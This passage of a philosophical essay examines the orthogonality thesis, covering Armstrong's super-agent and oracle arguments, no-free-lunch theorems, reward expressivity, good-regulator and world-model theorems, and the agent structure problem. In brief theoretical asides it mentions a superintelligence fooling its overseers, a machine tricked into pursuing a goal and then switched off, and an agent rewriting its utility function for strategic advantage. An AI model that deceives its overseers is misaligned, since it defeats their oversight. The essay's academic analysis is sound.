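To get from AIXI to agents that could exist, Armstrong imagined a super-agent with unlimited resources and some goal G. Its task is to design a machine that would accomplish G in our world. If this impossible super-agent succeeds, the machine it designs could exist.

He then listed what someone who denies the orthogonality thesis must accept about at least one goal G:

1. No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
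2. A designer with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to produce one.
3. A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years and great knowledge of AI.
4. A well-resourced society that was highly motivated to achieve G could not achieve it.
5. The same is true of any alien society.
6. No pattern of reinforcement learning could train an efficient intelligence to follow G.
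7. No evolutionary pressure could produce one.

Armstrong noted that the six later claims all follow from the first and show how strong it is. Someone with a good reason to accept the first claim would therefore accept the others too.

The fourth claim, which Armstrong thought ran against everything we know about human nature, is also open to question. A society that made paperclips because someone had threatened to destroy it otherwise would make them very well, but its final goal would be survival.

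Armstrong's use of threats suggests a reply. He proposed building the threatened agent and the gun wielder into a single machine. The gun wielder could be a simple program that measures progress towards G and punishes or erases the rest of the machine when progress is poor. The machine as a whole would then push towards G, so G is clearly its target. Whether G is also its final goal is less clear, since its intelligent part wants only to survive.

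Armstrong's argument from oracles is better. An oracle here is a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would follow from a decision. Armstrong would attach one to a human-level AI with goal G, which would ask about the results of different actions and take the action that best served G. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) quotes a similar remark by Yudkowsky that if a machine can work out how many paperclips each action leads to, "hooking up that answer to motor output" makes a paperclip-seeking agent.

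Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore explain why oracles are impossible, or why nobody could connect one to certain goals. Armstrong added that any superintelligence has to predict the results of its own actions, so a denier would have to claim that it loses this ability when its goal changes.

One weakness is that a human-level AI can ask the oracle only about plans it thinks of. If it thinks of ten mediocre plans, even a perfect oracle can only help it choose the best of them. To act with superhuman skill, it would have to ask which of all possible plans leads to the most paperclips. That is still a question of fact, but answering it requires searching through plans as well as predicting their results, so the oracle would have to be an excellent planner too.

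### Why these arguments leave a gap

AIXI and the machine with an oracle both keep their predictions separate from their targets. AIXI's weights change with evidence and could serve any utility function, so they work like beliefs. Its utility function stays the same even when outcomes score poorly on it, so it works like a desire. The machine with an oracle has the same two parts. These arguments support the orthogonality thesis for machines with analogues of beliefs and desires, but the no-belief defence concerns machines that have neither.

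Yudkowsky suggested a way of describing such agents that seems to remove the desire. In Arbital's explanatory article *Orthogonality Thesis*, a paperclip maximiser consists entirely of questions of fact: how many paperclips a policy would produce, and which policy would produce many. It never calculates whether anything is good. This is a useful reply to people who expect the machine to notice that its values are mistaken, because the machine makes no claims about value. But some part of the machine makes it calculate the number of paperclips instead of staples. That part persists when paperclips are scarce, and a programmer could change it without changing any of the machine's factual information, so it functions as a desire.

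### Copying a competent policy

One argument that does bear on the no-belief defence starts with a planner that is good at achieving G. Someone records what the planner would do in every situation it could meet, then stores the record in a lookup table or trains a network to reproduce it. The copy needs no separate world model or utility function. If the substitution argument provides planners for nearly any goal, copying them provides systems without these separate parts for the same goals.

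The chess network that learned from Stockfish's estimates is a real but approximate example, and it covers only one goal. A perfect copy would behave exactly like the planner, but it is unclear whether it would pursue the goal or only produce the behaviour.

Several accounts of goals give the same result for the copy and the planner. MacDermott and colleagues' measure uses only a system's choices, so both get the same score. The copy also reaches similar outcomes from different starting points. On Millikan's account, the copy's lines have the function of achieving G if people copied them because they achieved G.

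Kenton and colleagues' account asks whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. For the copy, the answer depends on what was recorded. Suppose the calculating cleaning robot checks the kitchen door every evening and updates its figures. If its maker records only what it does now when the light is on or off, the copy will keep going to the kitchen long after the door has stopped opening. If she records what the robot would do after every possible history of the door being open or shut, the copy will switch rooms on the same evening as the original. After 30 evenings there are 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) such histories.

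The full copy therefore adapts to everything the planner could have noticed, but the planner did all the planning in advance. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, object to defining goals in terms of behaviour for a related reason. If a goal is just a set of acceptable policies, an intelligent system can only carry out one of them or rewrite it in another form. They think intelligence must involve more than that, and instead define goals as preferences among histories, without reference to any particular environment.

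This objection gives more reason to doubt that the copy is intelligent than to doubt that it has a target. An engineer could use the full copy's target to predict where it would push the world, as reliably as with the planner. But Bostrom also requires skill at planning, so the copying argument, like the conversation table, helps him only if good enough behaviour counts as intelligence.

### Selecting by a chosen score

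Another argument doesn't depend on copying a planner. An engineer can run an evolutionary algorithm with any score she likes, and the selection process needs no beliefs. The amount of searching the algorithm has to do depends heavily on the score, as the example of the board of 20 switches shows.

*Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) sets out one of the simplest methods of this kind. The program starts with a random setting of n switches. It makes a copy in which each switch flips with probability 1/n, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well as the original. Then it repeats. The score could be, for example, the number of switches that match the target.

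With n = 20, the chance that a copy corrects one particular wrong switch and changes nothing else is (1/20) × (19/20)¹⁹, or about 1.9%. The more switches are wrong, the more ways there are to improve:

| Wrong switches | Chance of correcting exactly one and changing nothing else | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.9% | 5.3 trials |
| 5 | 9.4% | 10.6 trials |
| 1 | 1.9% | 53 trials |

Most of the time therefore goes on the last few switches. For large n, the expected total is close to e·n·ln n, where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. This gives about 163 trials for 20 switches. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives a more exact formula, e·n·ln n − 1.8925n + (e/2)·ln n + 0.5978, which gives about 130.

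Now suppose the perfect setting scores 1 and every other setting scores 0. A program that never repeats a setting will need about 524,000 trials on average, half the number of settings. That is roughly 4,000 times as many as with the match-counting score, although the best setting is the same.

With either score, the engineer can choose any of the board's 1,048,576 settings as the target, and under a given score the search takes the same amount of work for each of them. Partial credit makes the search take less work, because a match count shows how close a setting is to the target, whereas a score of 0 rules out only the setting just tried.

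Partial credit may be hard to arrange on a real problem, because the engineer has to know the target setting already to write the match-counting score. Researchers who want to cure a disease can recognise a cure, but they don't know in advance which features it will share with a failed drug.

### No free lunch

According to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014), David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search methods perform equally well on average across all possible functions to optimise. So a method that does better than blind search on some functions must do worse on others.

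Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* when the same is true of a smaller set of functions. When each function in the set is equally likely, all methods perform equally well on average if and only if the set is "closed under permutation". This means that shuffling which candidates get which scores in any function in the set always gives a function that is also in the set.

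Shuffling a score that rewards only one setting of the switch board gives another score that rewards only one setting, so the set of all such scores is closed under shuffling. No method can therefore beat 524,000 trials on average when every target is equally likely. If we shuffle a match-counting score, a setting with 19 correct switches might get the score that belonged to one with 3. The result no longer counts matches with any target setting, so the set of match-counting scores is not closed, and a method that makes small changes can do much better than chance.

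Igel and Toussaint argue that practical problems are unlikely to meet the condition. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* finds that, apart from a few extreme cases, no such theorem holds for functions of real numbers. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore gives little reason to doubt that one method could serve many useful goals. It does give good reason not to take "any goal" literally, because most possible rankings of the board's settings have no pattern that a search could use.

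The theorem limits searchers that learn about a score only by testing candidates. A planner that can read its own utility function may not need to search. If the function rewards only the state in which all 20 switches are on, the planner can turn them on without trying other combinations.

Selection also leaves open how the winning candidate works internally. If the candidates are programs for controlling a robot, a program with a world model might score best, and selection would then produce the belief-like part that Bostrom wanted to do without. The score doesn't fully determine the winner's target either, because candidates with different targets can score equally well in the situations the engineer tests.

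### Goals that intelligent systems may be unable to have

Armstrong agreed that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. He excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, even indirectly, such as impressing people who want the agent to be much less efficient. He also excluded goals too complex for an agent to function with, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to check each time.

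Goals with no pattern soon reach that size. An arbitrary ranking of the combined settings of 20 on-off switches needs a list of more than a million entries. With 300 switches, the list would have about 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A goal can also be short to state but impossible to pursue effectively. Yudkowsky's example uses SHA-512, a standard formula that turns any digital file into a string of 512 binary digits, so that even a tiny change to the file gives an unrelated string. The goal is to make the SHA-512 string for a record of the universe's quantum state equal 0 as often as possible. Hitting one particular string by trial and error would take about 10¹⁵⁴ attempts on average, and nobody knows how to work backwards from the string to a suitable state.

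Contradictory goals are a slightly different case. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody can make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Armstrong does not dispute this, but holds that an agent can have a goal it cannot reach. He counted trying to disprove a basic rule of logic as "a perfectly fine goal for an intelligence to have", because an agent could look for an inconsistency and fail.

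Some goals specify reasons as well as results. Yudkowsky's example is making paperclips for a final reason other than valuing paperclips. Such goals matter more for the no-belief defence than for other versions of the thesis. A machine without analogues of beliefs and desires might keep every promise, but it could not have the goal of keeping promises *because it believes that honesty is right*. Bostrom's system, if it exists, therefore cannot have a whole class of goals that people have.

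Some designs restrict goals further. AIXI in its usual form maximises only a reward signal that it receives as input. Arbital adds that a computable version of AIXI would not be easy to adapt to the goal of making huge diamonds, rather than receiving signals that indicate diamonds. Wyeth and Hutter's version allows many more goals, but it still assigns utility to histories of actions and observations. Two worlds that gave the agent the same history would have the same utility, even if only one contained any diamonds. These restrictions do not refute the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that each goal be possible for some design.

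### Tasks that a reward cannot express

Many learning systems get their targets from a *Markov* reward, one that depends only on the current situation and the latest step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that no such reward can express certain tasks. It defines one kind of task as a set of acceptable policies, which the reward must make equally good and better than all others. For example, no Markov reward can express the task of always moving in the same direction around a grid, whichever direction that is.

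A cleaning robot shows why such tasks cause trouble. Suppose it mops the kitchen and then the hall every evening, and can use water in either room. Its owner has only enough water for one room and wants exactly one room wet, but doesn't mind which. Let the rewards be *a* for a wet kitchen, *b* for a dry kitchen, *c* for a wet hall and *d* for a dry hall.

The two acceptable policies earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*, and the two unacceptable ones earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. Each pair adds up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

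Such tasks are common, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in worlds with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and fewer when the acceptable policies differed more. They also showed that there may be a reward that expresses a task in each of several environments, but no single reward that does so in all of them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines similar limits for tasks that combine several objectives or involve attitudes to risk.

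These results show the limits of one way of specifying a goal, so they are weaker evidence against the orthogonality thesis than they may seem. The cleaning robot's owner could reward a wet kitchen and a dry hall and get acceptable behaviour every night, but she couldn't express that the reverse would be equally good. If the robot's current situation included a record of what it had done in the kitchen, she could reward it for doing the opposite in the hall.

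Bowling and colleagues generalise this. If preferences among histories meet four standard conditions from decision theory, they have a utility function, and the reward for each step can be the resulting change in utility. Such a reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. A Markov reward can express exactly those preferences that also meet a fifth condition, about how preferences change when an extra step is added before a history. The more general reward requires memory, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited resources may not be able to calculate it.

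### Surroundings that punish a goal

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) raise a different problem in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. Suppose a paperclip maximiser could make ten more paperclips with Alice's help, and promises her three of them in return. She refuses, because it would have no reason to hand them over once she had helped. If it visibly changes its utility function so that it dislikes breaking promises, she will help and it will gain seven paperclips. Giving up part of its old goal is therefore the right decision by the standard of that goal.

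Miller and colleagues think the effect depends on how much competition an agent faces. An agent much more powerful than all others could keep any goal. One with a few strong rivals would change its goal somewhat, and one among many equals might abandon nearly all of its original goal to survive. They conclude that a particular level of intelligence and a particular goal may be compatible in some environments but not in all.

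Bostrom had already accepted that an agent might change its goals to make its commitments believable. Miller and colleagues' examples also concern which goals last, while Armstrong defended only the claim that, for each goal, an agent with that goal could exist at some time. The examples still matter for predicting what a machine will be doing in ten years.

They may apply less directly to a system without a separate utility function. The paperclip maximiser benefits from the change only if Alice can observe at least part of its utility function. A network that combines its target with everything else it has learned has no such part for her to observe, and its target would be harder to change without losing other skills.

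### Four meanings of "can"

The claim that a highly intelligent system can have any goal may mean that such a system is logically possible, that it is physically possible, that people could build it, or that it is no harder to build with one goal than with another. The arguments for the claim support some of these meanings better than others.

AIXI is enough to show that it is logically possible for an intelligent system to have any goal, if the system may have separate beliefs and desires. The lookup table is enough to show this for systems without them, if behaviour is what makes a system intelligent. Bostrom described his graph of possible agents in terms of logical possibility, but in his passage about the alien constitution he asks whether it is possible to *build* such a system.

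Neither example is physically possible, since no computer could run AIXI and the table would not fit in the universe. Armstrong's super-agent gives some reason to expect smaller agents with the same goals. For systems without separate parts, the copy would have to be small enough to exist and still handle situations that nobody had recorded. The chess networks show that this can work well in one game.

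Armstrong was more cautious about what people could build. He said his arguments made the thesis more likely but did not prove it. One is that if we can build a human-level AI, we could probably build one with any goal that a person has ever had. Another is that a moral machine might pursue a goal G for a day in return for a large enough reward afterwards. Its owners could switch it off before giving the reward and start a new copy the next morning.

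Armstrong concluded that anyone who denies the thesis for machines we could build must reject every such trick, and must also hold that a superintelligence could always fool its overseers. This is fair to say of people who think all superintelligent machines would end up with the same few goals. But someone who thinks only that a few goals are impossible for such machines can accept that the tricks work for most other goals.

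Yudkowsky distinguished a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that if a goal is tractable, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that the agent need not be complicated, inefficient or defective, because the only difficulty is working out how to achieve the goal. He tests this by imagining that aliens offer us a million dollars for every paperclip. If we could work out how to make a great many for the money, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could work it out at least as well.

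Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, doubted the strong form in comments on the article. He thought the only robust argument was that agents with unlimited computing power could probably have any goal, which doesn't address efficiency. For example, systems that simply spread their own influence might have an advantage, or directing a machine towards anything other than its inputs might use a constant share of its resources. Complex goals might also make a system slightly less efficient than simple ones would, because its parts would need to store more information about what they were for.

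Christiano thought a small loss of efficiency would be regrettable but not catastrophic. In his toy model, two projects compete and the more productive one wins. If luck typically changes a project's productivity by a factor of two, a project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time.

For a system that combines its target with its knowledge, how hard it is to set a particular target also depends on what the system can learn from. Researchers could train a chess network to win because they had Stockfish's estimates. To train an equally good network to keep both its knights until the end, they would first need a strong program with that goal, or a score that showed which moves helped.

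## Whether high capability requires beliefs and desires

A heating controller and a two-line robot work without clear analogues of beliefs and desires, but neither is very capable, and Bostrom's suggestion concerns systems of arbitrarily high intelligence. Since 1970 several researchers have tried to prove that anything good enough at controlling its surroundings must contain a model of them. If such a proof works, and if the model functions as a belief, then the no-belief defence fails because its first claim is false, no matter how freely engineers could choose the target.

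### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt is by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), they claimed that a regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two have the same structure.

In their set-up, a regulator responds to a system's state, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot with equal probability, and the regulator can heat a room, do nothing or cool it. If it always does nothing, the room has three equally likely temperatures, so the uncertainty is 1.58 bits. If it heats the room in cold weather and cools it in hot weather, so that the room is always at 20 degrees, the uncertainty is zero.

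Suppose the regulator picks at random between two actions when the weather is cold. If the actions lead to different temperatures, the regulator could make the outcome more predictable by always taking one of them. If they lead to the same temperature, the randomness is an unnecessary complication. So the simplest of the most successful regulators takes one fixed action in each state. The theorem proves little more than this, and the "model" in the paper's title is the list of which action goes with which state.

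The list need not contain information about the system. If the regulator could also seal the room so well that it stayed at 20 degrees in any weather, always sealing it would be as successful and simple as a rule can be. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *General agents contain world models*, and don't count a fixed rule as meaningful evidence of a model. The measure of success is also odd, because a room always at 5 degrees scores as well as one always at 20.

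John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the original paper on the theorem had what "may be the most misleading title and summary" he had seen on a mathematics paper. A commenter on the post quoted the mathematician John Baez, who got stuck on the original paper because it did not clearly state its hypotheses and conclusion.

Wentworth's repair replaces predictability with expected utility, lets the regulator have imperfect knowledge of the system, and sets a stricter standard for what counts as a model. Alfred Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) also allows imperfect knowledge, but keeps predictability as the measure of success. Imperfect knowledge matters because a regulator that can see only a barometer has to respond to the weather the reading makes likely. Two readings that make different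 weather likely may require different actions, in which case a regulator that treats them alike will do worse.

### The internal model principle

The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976, is a more exact result for a narrower class of machines. Under this principle, a controller can remove all lasting error only if it contains a copy of the process that generates the disturbances. The principle assumes that the controller and the system it controls are linear, roughly meaning that doubling every input doubles every output, and that the disturbances also come from a linear process. The controller must also work by feedback from the error, and the error must still disappear after small changes in the controlled system.

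The heating controller that keeps a running total of past errors is an example. With a steady 5 degrees outside, the total settles at the level that produces the 1,500 watts needed to hold the room at 20 degrees. A heater fixed at 1,500 watts would hold the same temperature only while the house stayed the same. If a draught raised the heat loss from 100 to 110 watts per degree, the room with the fixed heater would drop to 18.6 degrees and stay there. With the controller, the running total would grow until the room was back at 20 degrees.

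A controller that keeps a single running total of the error can fully offset only a constant disturbance. Suppose the temperature outside falls by 1 degree an hour, so the heater must supply 100 watts more every hour, and the running total raises the power by 50 watts an hour for each degree of error. The heater can keep up only if the room stays 2 degrees too cold. A second running total, which adds up the first, removes this error because the controller can then keep raising the power steadily even when the error is zero.

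The principle therefore does require the controller to reflect something about the outside world, but only the pattern of the disturbances (constant, steadily changing, or repeating every 24 hours). It would be a stretch to call this a belief, because the controller needs no information about weather or walls, and nobody could use its running totals for a different job.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

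Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a much stronger theorem about agents that can pursue many goals. Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent observes the state fully and can eventually get from any state to any other.

The simplest goals are to be in a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step, or eventually. A more complex goal can require several of these in order, and the number in the sequence is the goal's *depth*. Goals can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either make a series of repairs to a machine or find an engineer and report that the machine is broken.

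The agent is a policy that chooses an action based on a goal and everything that has happened so far. Richens and colleagues require that, for every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. They assume nothing about how the agent works or how it was trained.

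They then show how to work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a cleaning robot's kitchen door sticks, so a push opens it 70% of the time. An observer has the robot choose between two tasks by first pressing one of two buttons. The left button commits it to getting through the door at most *r* times in ten tries, and the right button commits it to getting through more than *r* times.

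When *r* is 6, the left-hand task has a 35% chance of success and the right-hand task 65%, so a perfect robot presses the right button. When *r* is 7, the chances are 62% and 38%, so it presses the left button. From this switch, the observer can work out that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. With a hundred tries, a switch at *r* = 70 narrows the range to between 69.4% and 70.4%. By repeating this for every state, action and result, the observer can build a complete world model without looking inside the robot.

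An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less accurate. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in estimating a probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a probability of 0.7, this gives:

| Depth of goals | Largest error if the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success (δ = 0.1) | Largest error if it achieves at least 10% (δ = 0.9) |
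|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

An agent that does this well on long enough goals must therefore have learned a great deal about its environment, even if it usually fails. It may still know nothing about rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, the error at a depth of 100 and a δ of 0.1 could be almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability.

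A short-sighted agent, one that is good only at goals it can achieve in a single step, needs to know which action is likeliest to work, but not how likely. For example, if a robot wants to get into the kitchen with its next move and pushing the door is likelier to work than anything else, it should push the door whether that works 90% of the time or 20%. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing definite about these probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the agent is perfect.

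They also tested the method on agents that break its assumptions. They trained these agents on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, however much training it had, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. This is encouraging, though an environment with 20 states is very small.

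### How far the theorem extends

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. Randomising does not let an agent avoid learning about its environment, although the estimates are worse. The proof for agents that randomise requires δ to be below one half. Cifuentes also showed that the theorem holds for agents that are good at far fewer goals than its original statement required.

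Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only good performance on average. His agents bet on whether some event will follow a series of actions, and he proves that an agent with a good record must usually bet correctly when the odds clearly favour one side. But correct bets don't reveal the exact odds, because the best bet is "open" whether a door is open 60% of the time or 90%. To recover the probability, an observer has to ask the agent to choose between betting on the door and entering lotteries with various known odds.

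Nayebi also proves that such agents need memory. Suppose the robot sees the kitchen light on. On half of these evenings, it saw the owner leave the door open earlier, so the door is 90% likely to be open now. On the other half, it saw her shut the door, so the door is only 10% likely to be open. A robot whose memory is the same in both cases must make the same bet in both, and will be right half the time on average. A robot that remembered what the owner did could be right 90% of the time.

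*World Models in Pieces* (2026) suggests that general agents are usually close to perfect only at a few critical steps, such as getting through a bottleneck. Where an agent falls short of the required performance, its policy may fit several environments equally well, so an observer can recover at best a partial world model.

According to an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024), agents that adapt to changes in their environment need more information about it. If the light and the door in a house always change together, a robot can achieve its goals there without information about which controls the other, but it needs that information once somebody disconnects the light.

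### Whether the information is a belief

Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to open problems for mathematicians, makes the same point about the theorem on changing environments, which leaves open whether the agent represents the causal model at all and, if so, how.

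This gap matters a great deal for the no-belief defence. Suppose the robot with the sticking door is a lookup table with one row for each value of *r* from 0 to 10. The robot presses the right button for seven of these values and the left button for the other four. An observer who reads all eleven rows can work out that the door opens about 70% of the time, but the table doesn't store that figure anywhere. If someone oils the hinge so that the door opens 95% of the time, the table won't change, although the rows for 7, 8 and 9 will now be wrong. Correcting one of them will leave the other two wrong. The information is in the policy, but no part of the robot works as a belief about the door.

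The difficulty may be partly about terminology. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" surprisingly ambiguous, and notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. The theorem shows that general agents have world models in this loose sense. However, Bostrom used the word "analogues", and an analogue of a belief has to function as a belief does.

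Nayebi's result about memory comes closer to showing that high capability requires beliefs. The memory's contents must change with what the agent observes, so they pass the evidence test for beliefs, and in his set-up the agent uses the same memory for every bet. But an agent could satisfy the theorem by keeping a complete record of its observations and looking up the right bet in a table that covers every possible record. The theorem shows which differences the agent must remember, but it doesn't show that the agent turns them into predictions.

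Some would say it is not worth distinguishing between having a belief and behaving as if one had it. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove that whenever a system succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can *interpret* it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as sensory input arrives. For example, one could interpret the heating controller's running total as a belief about how fast the house is losing heat.

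This theorem is in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance, and anyone who thinks that fitting the stance is all it takes to have beliefs will already reject the no-belief defence. The theorem applies to very simple regulators as well as highly capable ones, so it gives no reason to think that intelligence in particular entails having beliefs.

These results are also far from establishing the objection that Bostrom was answering. The probabilities that an agent has to learn concern the consequences of its actions. Even if it had to store them as beliefs, they would be beliefs about doors and steel, and an opponent would still have to show that a capable agent must acquire moral beliefs that motivate it.

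### Machines built for one goal

The theorem of Richens and colleagues covers agents that accept a goal as an input and perform well on a wide range of goals. It does not apply to a machine that only makes paperclips, because an observer cannot give that machine other goals to test what information it has about, for example, a sticking door.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much information about the environment a policy contains when it is optimal for a single reward. Such a policy does not contain full information about the environment, and some goals need very little. For example, a robot in a maze without loops can always reach the end by keeping its left hand on the wall, and it doesn't need to record anything about the maze.

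Making as many paperclips as possible is much harder than leaving a maze. A machine that did it well would have to find iron, run factories and deal with people who objected, and each of these is a goal of its own with many steps. So pursuing a single demanding goal seems likely to require nearly as much information about the world as pursuing a wide range of goals, though nobody has turned this argument into a theorem. As Nayebi remarks, no such theorem can show that an agent must keep track of differences that its goals never test.

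The exemption is of limited use to Bostrom because by intelligence he means a general skill. A machine that could plan only how to make paperclips would have that skill in just one area, like the chess networks. If a highly intelligent machine must be able to work out how to achieve almost any goal, even if it wants only one, the theorem probably applies to that ability.

### From behaviour to parts

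In 2019 the researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Researchers now call this the agent structure problem. *Agent structure problem*, a short summary of the research, calls this implication a "pre-formal conjecture", because nobody has yet stated it precisely enough to prove.

Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) tries to formalise the conjecture that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. Agent-like behaviour means robust optimisation, in which a policy steers many different environments towards outcomes that rank high. Agent-like structure has three parts: a world model that learns from observations, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their results, and a representation of values that picks the best result. These are close to the belief-like and desire-like parts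 that Bostrom wanted to do without, so a proof of the conjecture would seriously weaken the no-belief defence.

The lookup table is an obvious counterexample, since it can copy any good policy over a limited time without having any of the three parts. Altair therefore limits the length of the policy's description. A table that gives an action for every possible series of 100 yes/no observations needs 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, rows. Any policy of a reasonable size has to treat many series of observations alike, and it can do that well only if it uses some pattern in them.

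*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calculates how short a program must be for us to be sure it isn't a lookup table. A table with N inputs and N outputs, all different, takes at least 2N × log₂(2N) bits, even with the best possible compression. A 10,000-bit program that gives the right answer to 502 such inputs is therefore too short to be a table of them. This rules out only one kind of structure. A reader of the post objected that nearly all real programs mix calculation with lookup, and that it matters much more which calculation a program does.

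*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* goes a little further, considering machines with a fixed number of internal states in a series of ever larger environments. A lookup table eventually runs out of rows and must use a default action, so in the long run its performance grows no faster than that of a machine that always takes the same action. A policy that does better must contain at least two loops among its internal states, leading to different actions. Loops allow a finite machine to treat an unlimited number of inputs alike, for instance all those that end in a zero. According to the post, a machine with such loops is still a long way from being an agent.

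Altair hopes for a theorem showing that the minimum amount of agent structure in a policy rises as the policy performs better, runs for longer and has a shorter description. He admits that this may be false, because some policies may perform perfectly in the long run with no agent structure. He would find a proof of that equally exciting.

It is also unclear which behaviour should count as agent-like. A commenter on Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) suggested two awkward cases: a nuclear bomb, which robustly changes many distant objects, and a virus, which might steer a whole population towards coughing. The commenter did not think either refuted the conjecture. A bomb leaves things in disorder rather than in a narrow set of states, and one might say that whatever produced the virus did the planning. But if natural selection produced the virus, that reply works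 only if natural selection is a planner, which is very doubtful.

The size limit is the best argument against the no-belief defence because it applies to every machine anyone could build. A capable machine must therefore compress what it has learned. A compressed policy might well contain a reusable store of facts, since recording once that the door sticks takes less space than allowing for it in a million rows. But it might instead contain thousands of overlapping rules of thumb, each with a little information about the world and a little about what to do, and no theorem yet rules this out.

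### Looking inside trained networks

Researchers can also examine trained networks to see which structure they have. Richens and colleagues describe the usual method. A researcher trains a *probe*, a small program that predicts some fact, such as the position of a piece in a board game, from the activity inside the network. If the probe succeeds, the researcher edits that activity to represent a different position and checks whether the network's choices change accordingly.

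The second step is essential because a network might carry information that doesn't affect its choices, just as the rows of a table carry information about a door. If changing the stored position of one piece affects the network's choices as actually moving the piece would, something in the network functions partly as a belief.

Researchers can look for plans in the same way. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, a careless push can leave a box stuck against a wall many moves before the consequences show. Researchers could test whether a probe can read, from inside a network that plays the game, the route along which it will push each box, and whether overwriting that route makes the network push the box elsewhere.

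Richens and colleagues see mounting evidence that networks trained without an explicit world model learn an implicit one. They cite work by Bush and colleagues (2025), among others, as a sign that such networks may even learn to plan. Researchers have also found look-ahead inside one of Leela's chess networks. These findings count against treating a program that does no explicit search as an example of capability without planning, because its network may do the search internally.

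This evidence has limits. Researchers have to decide in advance what the probe should look for, and if the probe is powerful enough, it may be unclear whether the network contains the world model or the probe learned it. Findings about games with fixed rules may not carry over to messier tasks. The examples also show that training can produce belief-like parts, but not that every capable network must have them.

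### Acting as if one had a utility function

People sometimes cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern to show that a capable agent must have something like desires. It concerns choices between lotteries, which give various outcomes with known probabilities. The chooser must meet four conditions:

1. It can compare any two lotteries.
2. Its preferences do not go round in a circle.
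3. If it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. If it prefers A to B, it still does so after someone mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

By the theorem, such a chooser always picks the lottery with the highest expected utility, for some utility function. We can work out that function from the choices. Suppose a cleaning robot is indifferent between cleaning the hall for certain and a one-third chance of cleaning the kitchen, with nothing cleaned otherwise. If we assign a utility of 3 to a clean kitchen and 0 to no clean room, a clean hall must get 1. We could equally use 30, 0 and 10, or 103, 100 and 101, because the choices fix only the ratios of the differences between utilities.

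The robot could make these choices in several ways. It could store the utilities and multiply them by the probabilities. It could store only the number one third, and choose the kitchen whenever the kitchen's chance of being open is more than a third of the hall's. Or it could look up its choice for each pair of lotteries in a list. In the first two designs, an engineer could change the target by changing a stored number, so that number works like a desire. The third design has no such number, but the theorem still applies to it. The theorem shows that a consistent chooser acts *as if* it had a utility function.

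Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem that supplies probabilities as well as utilities, so a consistent chooser also acts as if it had beliefs. Richens and colleagues point out that this may mean little, because it may be possible to assign beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that picks every action at random, which requires no knowledge of the world.

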